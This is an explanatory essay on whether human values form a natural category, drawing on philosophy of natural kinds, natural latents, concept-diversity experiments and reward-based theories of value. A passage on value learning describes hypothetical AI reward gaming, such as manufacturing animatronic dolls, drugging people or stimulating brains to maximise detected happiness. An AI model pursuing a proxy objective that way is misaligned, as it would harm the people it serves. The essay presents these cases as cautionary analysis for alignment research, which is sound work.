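# Whether human values form a natural category, and what differences in taste mean for a single alignment target

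## What is being asked when people ask whether human values are a natural category?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or in line with what people value. In much of its literature, the target is "human values". This assumes that the phrase refers to something definite enough for a machine to learn, which raises the question of whether human values are a natural category, meaning a grouping that reflects structure in the world and not just someone's choice of where to draw the line. Philosophers also have a stricter notion, the natural kind, whose members share their properties for a reason, so that what one learns from some members holds for the rest.

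"Dog" is the usual example of a natural category. A child who has met four or five dogs can tell the next one from a cat, even if she has never seen the breed, and a modern image model can do the same after a few labelled photographs. Suppose the child and the model then watch five people buy lunch. One takes a cheese sandwich, one takes ham, and three take soup. Neither the child nor the model could say from this what "humans value" for lunch. After watching five hundred more customers, they could estimate well how many people in the queue will ask for ham, but they still could not identify a lunch that humans as such prefer.

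"Dog" describes an animal, whereas "good lunch" describes how a food suits an eater, but relational categories like this can still be quite consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, discusses the example of "poison" in *Unnatural Categories* (2008). Nobody could tell just by looking at hemlock, cyanide, carrots and water which of them belong together, but they could tell by seeing what a dose does to a person. Poison works as one category because human metabolisms are so alike, while palates differ more. So the question is partly how similar people are in what they value, and partly what sort of thing valuing is.

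### Values, preferences and tastes

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, as when Maria chooses a cheese sandwich over a ham one. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a preference in the economist's sense as a function that takes the state of the person and the state of the world and returns a choice. The function does not record the reason for the choice. Maria's ranking is the same whether she is a vegetarian, keeps kosher, or dislikes the texture of ham.

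A *taste* is a preference about one's own experience or consumption that implies nothing about what anyone else should prefer or do. Someone who likes vanilla ice cream does not think people who prefer pistachio are mistaken.

A *value* is what a person treats as worth wanting or doing, but more precise definitions differ. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, for example, its being open matters only as a means, while its allowing the intimacy they want from the friendship is a value. The paper finds the philosopher Iason Gabriel's definition, that values are facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote, too vague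 to work with. Under Taylor's definition, a machine could look for values in how people choose, but under Gabriel's, everyone's choices might fail to reflect them.

Sotala gives reasons not to treat values simply as preferences. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and a single preference ranking has trouble representing both desires. In one psychological test, children point at one of two trays and receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. If we inferred their values from their choices, we would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala presumes the children were unhappy with the result, though the experimenters did not report how they felt.

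Much alignment research defines human values by preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise and describe defining them by preference as a prominent way to make them usable. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, found that most of the 94 alignment papers they read never define values at all. The drawback, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), is that training on human feedback treats a deep moral commitment and a surface preference alike. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes richer models of value partly so that AI systems can distinguish enduring values from fleeting preferences.

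*Value learning* means having an AI system infer from data what people value, instead of having a programmer write it down. A music service does this on a small scale when it stops queuing ballads after a listener has skipped a dozen of them.

An *alignment target* is whatever an AI system's builders want to align it with. For a self-driving car with one passenger, that might be the passenger's wishes. For a system that could cause a global catastrophe, it might be the wishes of all humanity. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* criticises researchers for mostly picturing these two cases and neglecting the many in between. Even with one person, there are several possible targets. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, repeats Gabriel's list: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. An assistant that orders Maria's lunch could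 choose a different meal depending on whether it follows her instruction (the usual sandwich), her intention (something to eat before a two o'clock meeting, even if the shop has run out of the usual), her preference (a new soup she would pick if she knew about it), her interest (less salt) or her value (nothing from a factory farm).

Some researchers keep the phrase "human values" vague on purpose. In *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, explains that whenever he names a specific target, newcomers argue about that target, when the unsolved problem is how to point a mind at anything at all. He also uses "values" for something in people that he can't yet define but thinks is different from preferences, morals, goals and emotions. He prefers the term "alignment target" where it fits. A vague placeholder seems reasonable in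 discussions of engineering, but it doesn't help decide whether human values form a natural category, because that depends on what the placeholder stands for.

### Four claims behind one phrase

People who say that human values are, or are not, a natural category may have any of these claims in mind:

1. Valuing is one kind of mental state.
2. All humans value much the same things.
3. "What humans value" is a concept that any good predictor of human behaviour will form.
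4. There is an ideal set of values that people would endorse after reflection.

Writers often confuse these questions and treat evidence about one as evidence about another. Ice cream is a convenient example for distinguishing them because nobody has much at stake in it.

Sotala proposes a version of the claim about mental states, in which human values are concepts that abstract over situations where a person has been rewarded before, and that carry a positive or negative feeling. If something like this is right, the vanilla eater and the pistachio eater are in the same kind of state, directed at different flavours, much as two people who disagree about tomorrow's weather both have beliefs. The theory could be correct even if there is no flavour that humans in general value.

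People's different tastes in ice cream do seem to refute the claim that people value much the same things, and Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, denies that claim outright. Vinding describes the usual picture of alignment as a set of human preferences X, a goal function Y in the machine, and a map *f* from one to the other. Researchers give most of their attention to *f* and Y and rather little to X, although people disagree about values more than they tend to realise. Großmann adds that values conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may themselves shift the values by which people later judge them.

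How much the ice cream case proves depends on how finely one describes it. People disagree about pistachio, but almost all agree that ice cream should not make them ill. They can also agree on a list of things worth wanting and still differ over the weights, and making a decision requires both. In the discussion under *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposed that human values are the kinds of things a human-like mind can want, along with their extrapolations. The reply was that such minds can want chocolate cake, but the definition doesn't specify how much chocolate cake matters compared with avoiding disease.

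The claim that good predictors will learn a concept of what people value leaves open which things people value, so one can accept it and still reject the idea that people value the same things. Suppose a company runs ice cream vans and trains a model to forecast what each regular customer will order. The customers differ, so the model will do better if it represents what each one likes, and it can do this without finding a flavour that everyone likes. The variety even helps the model form a concept of liking, because if everybody always ordered vanilla, it could predict "vanilla" every time without one. Whether the same holds for values in general, and whether different predictors would arrive at the same concept, is much less clear than this example makes it seem.

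That leaves the ideal set. In the same LessWrong discussion, one participant held that "values" and "preferences" can refer to the whole process by which a person's wants might develop, so it is misleading to treat either word as meaning current wants. The other asked only that people who mean this say so, for example by specifying the preferences someone would have after thinking for many hours. Reflection might well lead the vanilla eater to give up dairy if she came to believe that dairy farming is cruel, but it is hard to see what reasoning would make her prefer pistachio. Someone could therefore expect reflection to make people agree more about cruelty but not about flavour. Someone could also doubt that there is any ideal set and still grant that valuing is a single kind of mental state.

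(Ice cream also appears in an unrelated argument about evolution, in which Yudkowsky cites the human desire for it as a case of a mind not wanting what the process that shaped it selected for, and Quintin Pope replies, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, that evolution never had any ice cream to select against.)

### Why the answer matters

A learner that already has a category needs only a few examples to work out which category its teacher means. For example, a technique called textual inversion takes a few pictures of an object or a style and finds the matching spot in the space of images that an image generator has already learned. *Natural Categories Update*, a LessWrong post from about 2022, considers a stronger and more general claim, that a trained network has any concept that a few words or pictures can convey to a person who already has it. If "friendly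 AI" were such a concept, alignment would take almost no further work. The post doubts that it is, because "friendly intelligence" seems too nebulous to have a single meaning.

The items on a stranger's shopping list, such as eggs, batteries and a birthday card, give no clue to the next item, so the only way to convey the list is to read it out. If human values are like that, someone has to specify them piece by piece, and *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why this tends to go wrong. One of its examples is Bill Hibbard's proposal to train a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and postures, and then build a powerful AI to bring about as many of them as possible. The highest-scoring plan would be to manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that trigger the recogniser. A rule that the emotions must come from real humans could lead the AI to drug people,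 and a further rule against drugs could lead it to stimulate their brains directly. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad for them even though it scores very well.

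As an alternative, Soares suggests that engineers might be able to train a system to recognise what is valuable, just as they can train one to recognise cats in videos even though nobody can write down a workable rule for doing so. Unlike a cat recogniser, which only sorts images, a value learner has to sort outcomes and pursue the ones it rates highest, so it will seek out outcomes it has wrongly rated highly. These errors may also be hard to notice. In an old machine-learning parable, a classifier appears to detect tanks hidden in woodland but has learned to detect brightness, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and all those without on a sunny one. A value learner trained on examples of happy people could similarly mistake animatronic dolls for them, since hardly anyone would think to include such dolls in the training data with the label "worthless".

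Yudkowsky's *Unnatural Categories* raises the further difficulty that some category boundaries come from the values themselves. Suppose one poison destroys a kidney and another destroys most of the brain while the body goes on breathing. People call only the second fatal, because they care far more about brains than about kidneys. Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of the person drawing it, and he thinks most of the things people value for their own sake, including happiness, are unnatural in this sense. Even paperclips become a problem once somebody values them for their own sake. An AI trained on many paperclips, with staples and gluesticks as near misses, may sort new examples perfectly and later come up with molecule-sized paperclips. Its maker would have rejected those after some agonising, but never thought to include them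 in the training set.

A reader replying to MinibearRex's repost of the essay objected that the test makes either no category natural or all of them, depending on whether every rational being must use the category whatever its values or the category only has to be recognisable in principle. All categories pass the weaker test because an outsider can construct "what this agent would count as a paperclip" from the ideas of an agent and its goals, without sharing those goals. The objection works against a yes-or-no test, but there is still a difference of degree between "paperclip" as an office worker uses it, where holding some papers together settles nearly every case, and "true happiness", where people who know all the same facts can still disagree. The objection also supports the claim about prediction, because the boundary Maria draws around good ice cream is a fact about her that a system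 could learn by observing her for long enough.

Learning the concept of human values would not make an AI system care about them. Soares uses contraception as an example. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not feel bound by that. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is more hopeful. Current AI systems need to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness at a very early stage, and the essay argues that this makes those concepts more likely to shape the systems' motivations. It grants that a system can still know what honesty is and not be motivated by it.

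## What makes "dog" a natural category?

Philosophers who agree that "dog" is a natural category still disagree about what makes it one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists six features that they have proposed as marks of a natural kind:

- its members share natural properties;
- what one learns from some members holds for others;
- it figures in laws of nature;
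- its members belong together as a kind, which white objects do not, even though they share a natural property;
- it nests inside larger kinds and never partly overlaps another;
- it has a sharp border, with no smooth transition to its neighbours.

Chlorine has all six features. Its nuclei have seventeen protons and argon's have eighteen, and no element can fall between them. Dogs share many properties, a person can learn about dogs in general by studying a few, and the category nests neatly, since every dog is a mammal and no dog is a cat. But it is doubtful that there are laws of nature about dogs, and wolves became dogs gradually. So anyone who counts "dog" as a natural kind has to explain which of the six features matter.

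### Why dogs have no essence

Essentialists hold that every kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all its members have and nothing else has. For gold, that property is having 79 protons in the nucleus. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a metal that looked just like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold. Similarly, he argued that if some animals looked like tigers but turned out to be reptiles, they would not be tigers. But the tiger argument shows only that a tiger has to be a mammal, which doesn't distinguish tigers from cows.

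It is hard to find a property that defines dogs the way having 79 protons defines gold. Some dogs have lost a leg, some breeds have no fur, and basenjis hardly bark. Genes don't help much either, because new mutations appear in every generation and dogs can still breed with wolves. Nobody could pick out the first dog, because each animal in the line from wolf to dog resembled its parents about as closely as puppies do today. John Locke thought truly natural species would have gaps between them, but he saw only smooth gradations and concluded that people had drawn the borders.

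Looking for the essence inside the animal also has a problem. The biologist Ernst Mayr defined a species as a breeding population that is reproductively isolated from others. Suppose a population splits into two groups that can no longer breed with each other, although nothing in the animals' bodies has changed. On Mayr's definition, at least one of the groups is now a new species. Some essentialists accept this and say that the essence of a species can be a relation between its members. That seems a fair reply, and the relation helps explain why dogs are alike, since animals that breed with one another share genes. But it isn't clear what calling the relation an essence adds to this explanation.

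### Properties that stay together

The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a kind is a family of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is required for membership. He called these families homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. Biological species were his main example.

The cluster for dogs would include a keen nose, a tail, barking, live-born puppies, teeth suited to meat and a readiness to live with people. Several mechanisms keep these traits together. Puppies get their genes from two dogs, so the same pool of genes keeps mixing. An embryo develops as a whole, and one that departs too far from the usual plan dies before birth. People have also fed and bred some dogs over others for thousands of years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses human height to illustrate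 how traits stay clustered. Hardly anyone grows taller than 2.5 metres, and the rare exceptions usually have serious disorders and often die young. They therefore have fewer children than other people, so extreme height does not spread even though it keeps appearing.

Such a kind has vague boundaries because the mechanisms make departures from the cluster rare but not impossible, and some departures persist and change the cluster. A wolf-dog cross has many of the properties in both clusters, and there may be no fact about which one it belongs to. Chlorine has a sharp boundary because, under the laws of physics, a nucleus can't have seventeen and a half protons. So Boyd can treat both dogs and chlorine as kinds held together by something in the world, with boundaries that differ because different things hold them together.

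Things can also share a cluster of properties without a common underlying cause. People long thought jade was one mineral, but the name covers two that happen to look alike. Someone who carefully measured the hardness of one piece and assumed the figure held for all jade would be wrong about much of it.

Boyd's account requires us to identify the mechanisms that hold a cluster together, and Carl Craver, a philosopher of science, doubts that we can do this without some convention. Strays sometimes mate with wolves, for example, so someone has to decide where the interbreeding that holds dogs together stops. Someone also has to decide when two mechanisms are of the same sort. Matthew Slater drops the requirement and proposes that a cluster counts as a kind if it is stable enough for people to use in prediction and explanation, whatever makes it stable. Anjan Chakravartty thinks that accounts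 this liberal end up as conventionalism, the view that our classifications reflect our interests and none is objectively better than the others. I find Slater's version easier to apply but Boyd's more informative, because if we know what holds a cluster together, we also know when to expect its properties to stop occurring together.

### What carries over to the next dog

Slater's proposal is close to an older view, that a natural kind is any category that supports reliable induction. "Dog" is such a category, since a vet who learns that chocolate has poisoned a spaniel can warn the owner of a collie. "White thing" is not, because finding that a white wall is damp gives no information about white swans.

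The philosopher W. V. O. Quine took up this view because of a puzzle about which inductions to trust. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman made up for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. The same evidence therefore seems to support both the prediction that the next emerald, dug up after that date, will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. Quine answered that green emeralds resemble one another in a way that grue ones do not, and that induction works when it follows real resemblance. He thought that evolution had given people a rough sense of which things are alike, and that science then corrects it. For example, people feel strongly that things of the same colour belong together, but physics finds no deep similarity among them. Zoologists can ask how recently two animals had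 a common ancestor instead of how alike they are.

If supporting any induction were enough to make a category natural, too many categories would qualify. Positively charged objects repel one another, and a physicist can confirm this on a few of them and rely on it for the rest. But these objects include uranium nuclei and a glass rod rubbed with silk, which hardly seem to form a kind. "Dog" differs in how many inductions it supports. From an object's charge we can predict how it will behave near other charges and little else, while knowing that an animal is a dog lets us predict its diet, diseases, lifespan, hearing and response to a thrown stick. On this view, being a natural kind is a matter of degree, and "dog" is a highly natural category even though it has no sharp border or essence.

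### What survives at a distance

None of this explains how separate learners come to have the same category. A one-megabyte photograph contains eight million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible photographs and 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort them into "dog" and "not dog". A learner who considered all of these ways equally likely would need a label for practically every possible photograph, but a child needs only a handful of labels. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) concludes that a child must do nearly all the work of finding things for words to refer to before hearing the words.

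John Wentworth's explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes it as two claims. The first is that the information about a system that matters far away from it, in space or later in time, is much smaller than the system itself. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use roughly the same summaries of the system.

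Wentworth describes everyday abstraction as summarising whatever information from one chunk of the world is relevant far away. A terrier in a garden, for example, contains something like 10^27 atoms. Each atom affects the atoms near it, but collisions soon scramble any trace of what a particular atom was doing. Only a few facts about the terrier still make a difference to a postman at the gate, such as that it is a dog, that it is small and that it is running towards him. A cat on the wall has a different brain and different concerns, but much the same information can reach it.

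An early result, the telephone theorem, makes part of this precise. Suppose a state of the world X₀ influences X₁, which influences X₂, and so on, with each step depending only on the one before, as when children whisper a message along a line. The mutual information between X₀ and Xₜ measures how much someone could learn about X₀ from Xₜ. It can't rise as *t* increases or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along the chain, each step therefore passes on almost everything about X₀ that reached it. Details that the children garble drop out early, and whatever remains after a hundred whispers will probably survive the next one. The theorem doesn't show that the surviving summary is short or that it resembles any human concept, because that part of the hypothesis depends on what our universe is like.

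### Natural latents

The later version of the theory replaces distance with two conditions on a variable. A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world and Λ a latent. Wentworth and Lorell call Λ a *natural latent* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets both conditions:

- *Mediation.* For someone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
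- *Redundancy.* Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. For redundancy, the approximate version is H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, where H is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after seeing part *i*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. A thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the container, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one corner from those in another.

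Suppose Carol has a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, but she doesn't know this and considers every bias equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Before she starts, she should expect 500 heads in the second batch. If the first batch has 720 heads, she should raise that to about 720. But if she had known from the start that the bias was 70%, she would have expected 700 heads in the second batch whatever happened in the first, so the bias satisfies mediation. It also approximately satisfies redundancy. The number of heads in a batch usually falls within 30 of 700, so she can estimate the bias to within about three percentage points from either batch alone.

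How well the conditions hold depends on how finely Carol states the bias. If she rounds it to the nearest hundredth, she will often get different answers from the two batches. If she rounds to the nearest tenth, the answers will usually agree, but the rounded figure loses some information that the batches share. If the parts are three single tosses instead of two long batches, there is no good natural latent, because one toss leaves nearly every bias possible. A single head should move her estimate only from a half to two thirds.

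For similar reasons, the general facts about dogs are not a natural latent over individual dogs. Someone whose only dog had three legs would get the number of legs wrong. But two random groups of a thousand dogs would give nearly the same picture of dogs in general, and someone who already had that picture would learn little about one group from the other. Defining "dog" by the statistics of groups of dogs may seem circular, but programs that sort data into clusters handle the same circularity by starting with a guess about which items belong together. They then calculate the average of each group, reassign each item to the nearest average, and repeat these two steps until no item changes group. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, but usually only to a few.

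### What the theorems prove

The central theorem is that one variable determines another if the first mediates between the parts and anyone could work out the second from either part alone. This is because the parts share information only through the mediator, so any information in both parts must also be in the mediator.

Wentworth and Lorell test this on Carol's coin by having her record only whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result, compared with one bit for a fair toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half, which take up about 6% of the possible range and could produce a majority of either heads or tails. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most twice as much uncertainty about the result,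 or about 0.12 bits.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that mediates between the parts and the largest that can be determined from either part alone. So any two natural latents over the same parts must carry the same information, at least approximately.

Another theorem concerns translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses to account for everything that connects the two parts, if and only if hers is natural. To see why, suppose Bob has no general idea of dogs and simply remembers every dog in the first group. His latent still accounts for everything that connects the two groups, because someone who knows everything about the first group has nothing more to learn from it about the second. Alice's latent must therefore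 be something one could work out from the first group alone. Bob might equally have memorised the second group, so one must also be able to work out her latent from that group alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The researchers also used a looser definition that let a natural latent include irrelevant noise, such as the coin's bias together with the result of an unrelated dice roll. They conjectured that whenever a noisy latent exists, a clean one does too, with errors of about the same size. Their first proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, contained an invalid step that they could not repair, but they found a new proof a year later.

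### Where the theory runs out

Alice's guarantee depends on assumptions that may fail for real minds. She and Bob have to predict the same things about the two parts, and they have to agree on how to divide the world into parts. In March 2023, critics of an earlier version of the theory showed how much the division can matter, using the example of two particles on a line that are always both to the left of a certain point or both to the right of it. If we describe the particles by their two positions, either position reveals which side they are on, so the positions share that information. If we describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the two quantities have no such overlap, yet physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that because causes in our universe act locally, there is a strongly preferred way to divide it into parts. The critics were not convinced,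 since the centre of mass is a reasonable quantity to use.

They also pointed out that having information doesn't mean being able to use it. A well-encrypted message and its key together contain all the information in the original, but they may be useless to someone who doesn't know how to decrypt it. Alice's concept could likewise be a function of Bob's that is far too hard for anyone to compute. Wentworth agreed that the theory did not address this. He also accepted the complaint that the theorems described infinite distances, when useful abstractions exist at finite ones. For example, how fast a gear is turning matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems have explicit error bounds and do not need infinite distances, which largely answers that complaint. They still concern only what one could translate in principle, however hard the computation.

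Some everyday concepts also fit the conditions badly. A single atom is not enough to tell a dog from a cat, and neither are most very small clumps of atoms, although a few hairs might be. Wentworth has said that strict redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday abstractions and that finding the right one is an open problem. Too many concepts also qualify as natural latents. "Grey dogs with three legs" has general properties that one could estimate from two large groups of such dogs, but few people have any use for the category. The theorems show which concepts would translate between minds, but not which ones a given mind will form. Wentworth and Lorell expect that a learner with limited memory will tend to keep the smallest sufficient summary, but they offer this only as an intuition.

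### Whales, fish and tomatoes

A vet treating a stranded whale should think of it as a mammal. It breathes air, is warm-blooded and feeds its young on milk, so knowing about cows will help her more than knowing about cod. An engineer who wants to know how a whale moves through water would do better to start from tuna and sharks. Whales have streamlined bodies, fins and powerful tails, as many fish do, because animals of other shapes waste energy when they swim. "Mammal" and "fish-shaped swimmer" are both property clusters, and each has a mechanism that explains why its properties occur together. For mammals the mechanism is common descent, and for the swimmers it is the physics of water. Biologists prefer "mammal" because it supports far more inductions, but the engineer is also right to group whales with fish when studying how they swim.

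Counting both "mammal" and "fish-shaped swimmer" as natural kinds breaks the rule that natural kinds never partly overlap, since some mammals are fish-shaped swimmers and most are not. The philosopher John Dupré rejects the rule. He points out that gardeners count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, but botanists put neither in the genus *Lilium*. His position, which he calls promiscuous realism, is that there are countless good ways to sort the world, each suited to some interest, and that the similarities they pick out are real. A person's purpose determines which question they ask, but whether a category gives good answers to it depends on facts about the world.

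The same thing can happen with natural latents. Suppose two sealed cylinders of gas push against each other through a movable piston until it comes to rest. The pressure is then the same on both sides, but the temperatures may differ. Someone comparing the two cylinders will find that they share a pressure, while someone comparing different corners of a single cylinder will find that they share a temperature too. Both choices of variable are valid, because the two people are comparing different parts of the world.

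Courts sometimes have to choose between two good categories. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. Botanists call them fruits, but the Court reasoned that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words.

### How far people share even these concepts

Courts can appeal to ordinary meaning only if people mean roughly the same thing by a word. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested this with ten animals: finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave half of them animals and half well-known American politicians. Each person in the animal group was given one target animal and chose which animal in each of 36 pairs was more like it, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every pair came up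 twice, so that the researchers could separate real differences between people from carelessness. The participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

When asked a second time, people gave the same answer in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random. Average agreement between different people was only 50%. The reported figure is as low as 33% for some words, which is below the minimum possible for simple agreement on two-way choices in a large group, so it may measure something stricter. The researchers then used a statistical model to sort people into groups with similar answers, adding a group only when the data justified the extra complexity. With about 100 people per word, this produced 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician. The chance that two random people had the same version ranged from 14% to 70% across the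 animals and from 13% to 33% across the politicians.

The participants mostly didn't realize this. Except on questions where nearly everyone agreed, they expected about two thirds of people to share their answer, even when almost nobody did.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. Their answers indicated between 6 and 11 versions of the concept of each animal. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

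One objection is that two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful and still identify the same animals as seals. Marti and colleagues measured what people associate with an animal and what they compare it to, not which animals they would call seals. The model also assumes that people come in distinct types, so it may impose groups on views that vary continuously. On the other hand, the participants were fairly uniform and answered a limited set of questions, and the researchers think a broader study would find more variety. "Dog" was not among the ten animals, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be an exception. People can share a category well enough to use the word without trouble and still differ measurably in what they think its members are like.

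### Tests for a candidate category

These accounts suggest some questions to ask about any candidate, including valuing:

1. Do its properties occur together more often than chance would predict, and what keeps them together?
2. Does what one learns from a few members hold for new ones, and on how many different questions?
3. For someone who knows the general facts about the category, does one sample still help to predict another? In a good category it helps very little.
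4. Could two people work out the same general facts from separate samples?
5. Do learners with different designs and experiences form the category, and can they translate between their versions in practice?
6. What purpose does the category serve, and does its boundary move when the purpose changes?

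## Is valuing one kind of mental state?

Maria likes vanilla ice cream, avoids pork because her religion forbids it, loves her son, and thinks it is unfair for a café owner to keep the waiters' tips. All four could go on a list of her values. They belong to one psychological kind only if they are alike in some way that supports predictions, so that a psychologist who studied her liking for vanilla would also learn something about her love for her son.

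A single word can cover several kinds of mental state. In *The Disunity of Morality* (2017), the philosopher Sinnott-Armstrong gives memory as an example. Brain lesions left the patient H. M. with very little memory for events, but he kept most of his memory for facts and skills. Neuroscientists who looked for the basis of memory in general never found one, and they made more progress once they studied its types separately. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks morality is similar. Even if he is right, valuing in general could still be one kind of state, because part of a natural kind need not be a natural kind itself. Mammals are a natural kind, for example, even though white mammals are not.

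### Values as the brain's estimate of reward

Sotala's definition of values, as concepts that carry a positive or negative feeling, would put all four of Maria's states in one kind. It draws on reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards what to do. Reward is what the agent gets at a particular moment, while the value of a situation is the total reward it can expect from then on. For an agent in situation *s* that chooses its actions by some policy π, this is

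V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | start in s, follow π],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each later step and E means the average over what might happen. Standing outside an ice cream shop gives Maria no pleasure, but it has a high value because she can easily get from there to eating ice cream. The street that leads to the shop has some value for the same reason.

Evolution determines what counts as a reward. An animal can't observe how many descendants it will have, so its brain can't reward it for that directly. Natural selection favours brains that reward whatever tended to help the animal's ancestors reproduce. The rewarded behaviour need not be useful immediately. In one simulation that Sotala describes, agents could do nothing to improve their fitness in the first half of their lives. The reward function that worked best overall rewarded them for practising simple skills that they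 would need later. Children may like to play for the same reason.

An agent also learns faster if it groups together situations with similar prospects. A system that DeepMind trained to play Atari games did this without being instructed to. In Space Invaders, it formed similar representations of some screens that looked quite different, because they were about equally good for the player. Sotala suggests that human concepts form in much the same way, and that the brain stores their value at least partly as a feeling.

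Feelings behave somewhat like a value function. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when short of salt they start to want it before they have tasted it in that state. Someone with a fear of snakes may start to avoid zoos, and then any conversation that might lead to an invitation to the zoo. A reinforcement learner similarly passes the value of a situation back to the situations that tend to come before it.

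Moral judgments may work this way too. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say this was wrong. Many then mention birth defects, although the story practically rules them out. Haidt concludes that the judgment usually comes first and the reasons later. On Sotala's account, the idea of sibling incest carries a strong negative feeling, and the judgment follows from it. Maria's feeling about pork would be the same sort of state, except that she acquired it from the people who raised her.

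If this is right, some findings about vanilla should carry over to pork. Both feelings should spread to things Maria associates with the food, and both should depend on her circumstances. The second prediction is doubtful. Hunger will make her like vanilla more and may even make her want pork, but it probably won't make her think eating pork is all right.

Sotala also acknowledges gaps in the theory. Wanting something and liking it involve separate processes in the brain, and he concentrates on liking because he suspects it matters more. He wouldn't have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas. The brain may also have several reinforcement learning systems instead of one, in which case "value", like "memory", could be a single word for the work of several systems.

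### Many drives from one process

Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why people care about things other than reproducing, even though natural selection favours traits only for their effect on reproduction. A person who wanted only to reproduce, and who knew enough biology, would eat without needing to enjoy food and would see no point in sex with birth control. But brains were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan so far ahead. Animals ate sugary food in autumn because it tasted good, without being able to work out that it would help them survive the winter and mate in spring.

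When our ancestors became able to plan, they used this ability to get more of what they already enjoyed. People therefore have many separate desires, including for sugar, sex, status, music and the company of their children, and they pursue them whether or not this helps them reproduce.

In Yudkowsky's account, human desires evolved to solve different problems. This is a good reason to doubt that there is one thing everyone ultimately wants, but a weaker reason to doubt that wanting is one kind of state. The desires he describes all work by rewarding a brain that learns, as Sotala's theory requires. His account would count against that theory only if different desires, such as love for a child and a taste for sugar, turned out to depend on different learning systems.

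### Differences that matter to a learner

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that alignment researchers treat values as interchangeable when they actually come from many different mechanisms, such as reflexes, emotions, social norms and taboos. He imagines a working mother telling a household AI system what she likes. Her list includes chocolate croissants, blue silk dresses, her baby's safety, promotions at work, criminal justice reform and Sunday Mass. Miller thinks the system would serve her better if it knew what type of value each of these was, because the types differ in several ways:

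- People readily trade a hotel preference for a lower price, but many refuse to trade a religious commandment for anything.
- Knowing that someone is an Orthodox Jew or a devout Muslim helps in guessing what they eat, but not which films they like.
- Hardly anyone pretends to prefer a window seat, while people often profess political and religious values that they don't live by.
- Disgust at certain foods may be fixed by the age of ten, but a liking for new cuisines can develop well into middle age.

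A system that ignored these differences might learn that a discount gets Maria to switch from vanilla to chocolate, and infer that a larger discount would get her to eat bacon. Miller accepts that a system with enough data might discover the types for itself, but people would still need a way to check that it had found the right ones.

A category can be varied and still be a natural category. Greyhounds and pugs have different health problems, but a vet knows a great deal about any dog before learning its breed. It is hard to think of much that we know about any value before learning its type, except that it has some influence on what the person does.

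### Whether there is anything to find

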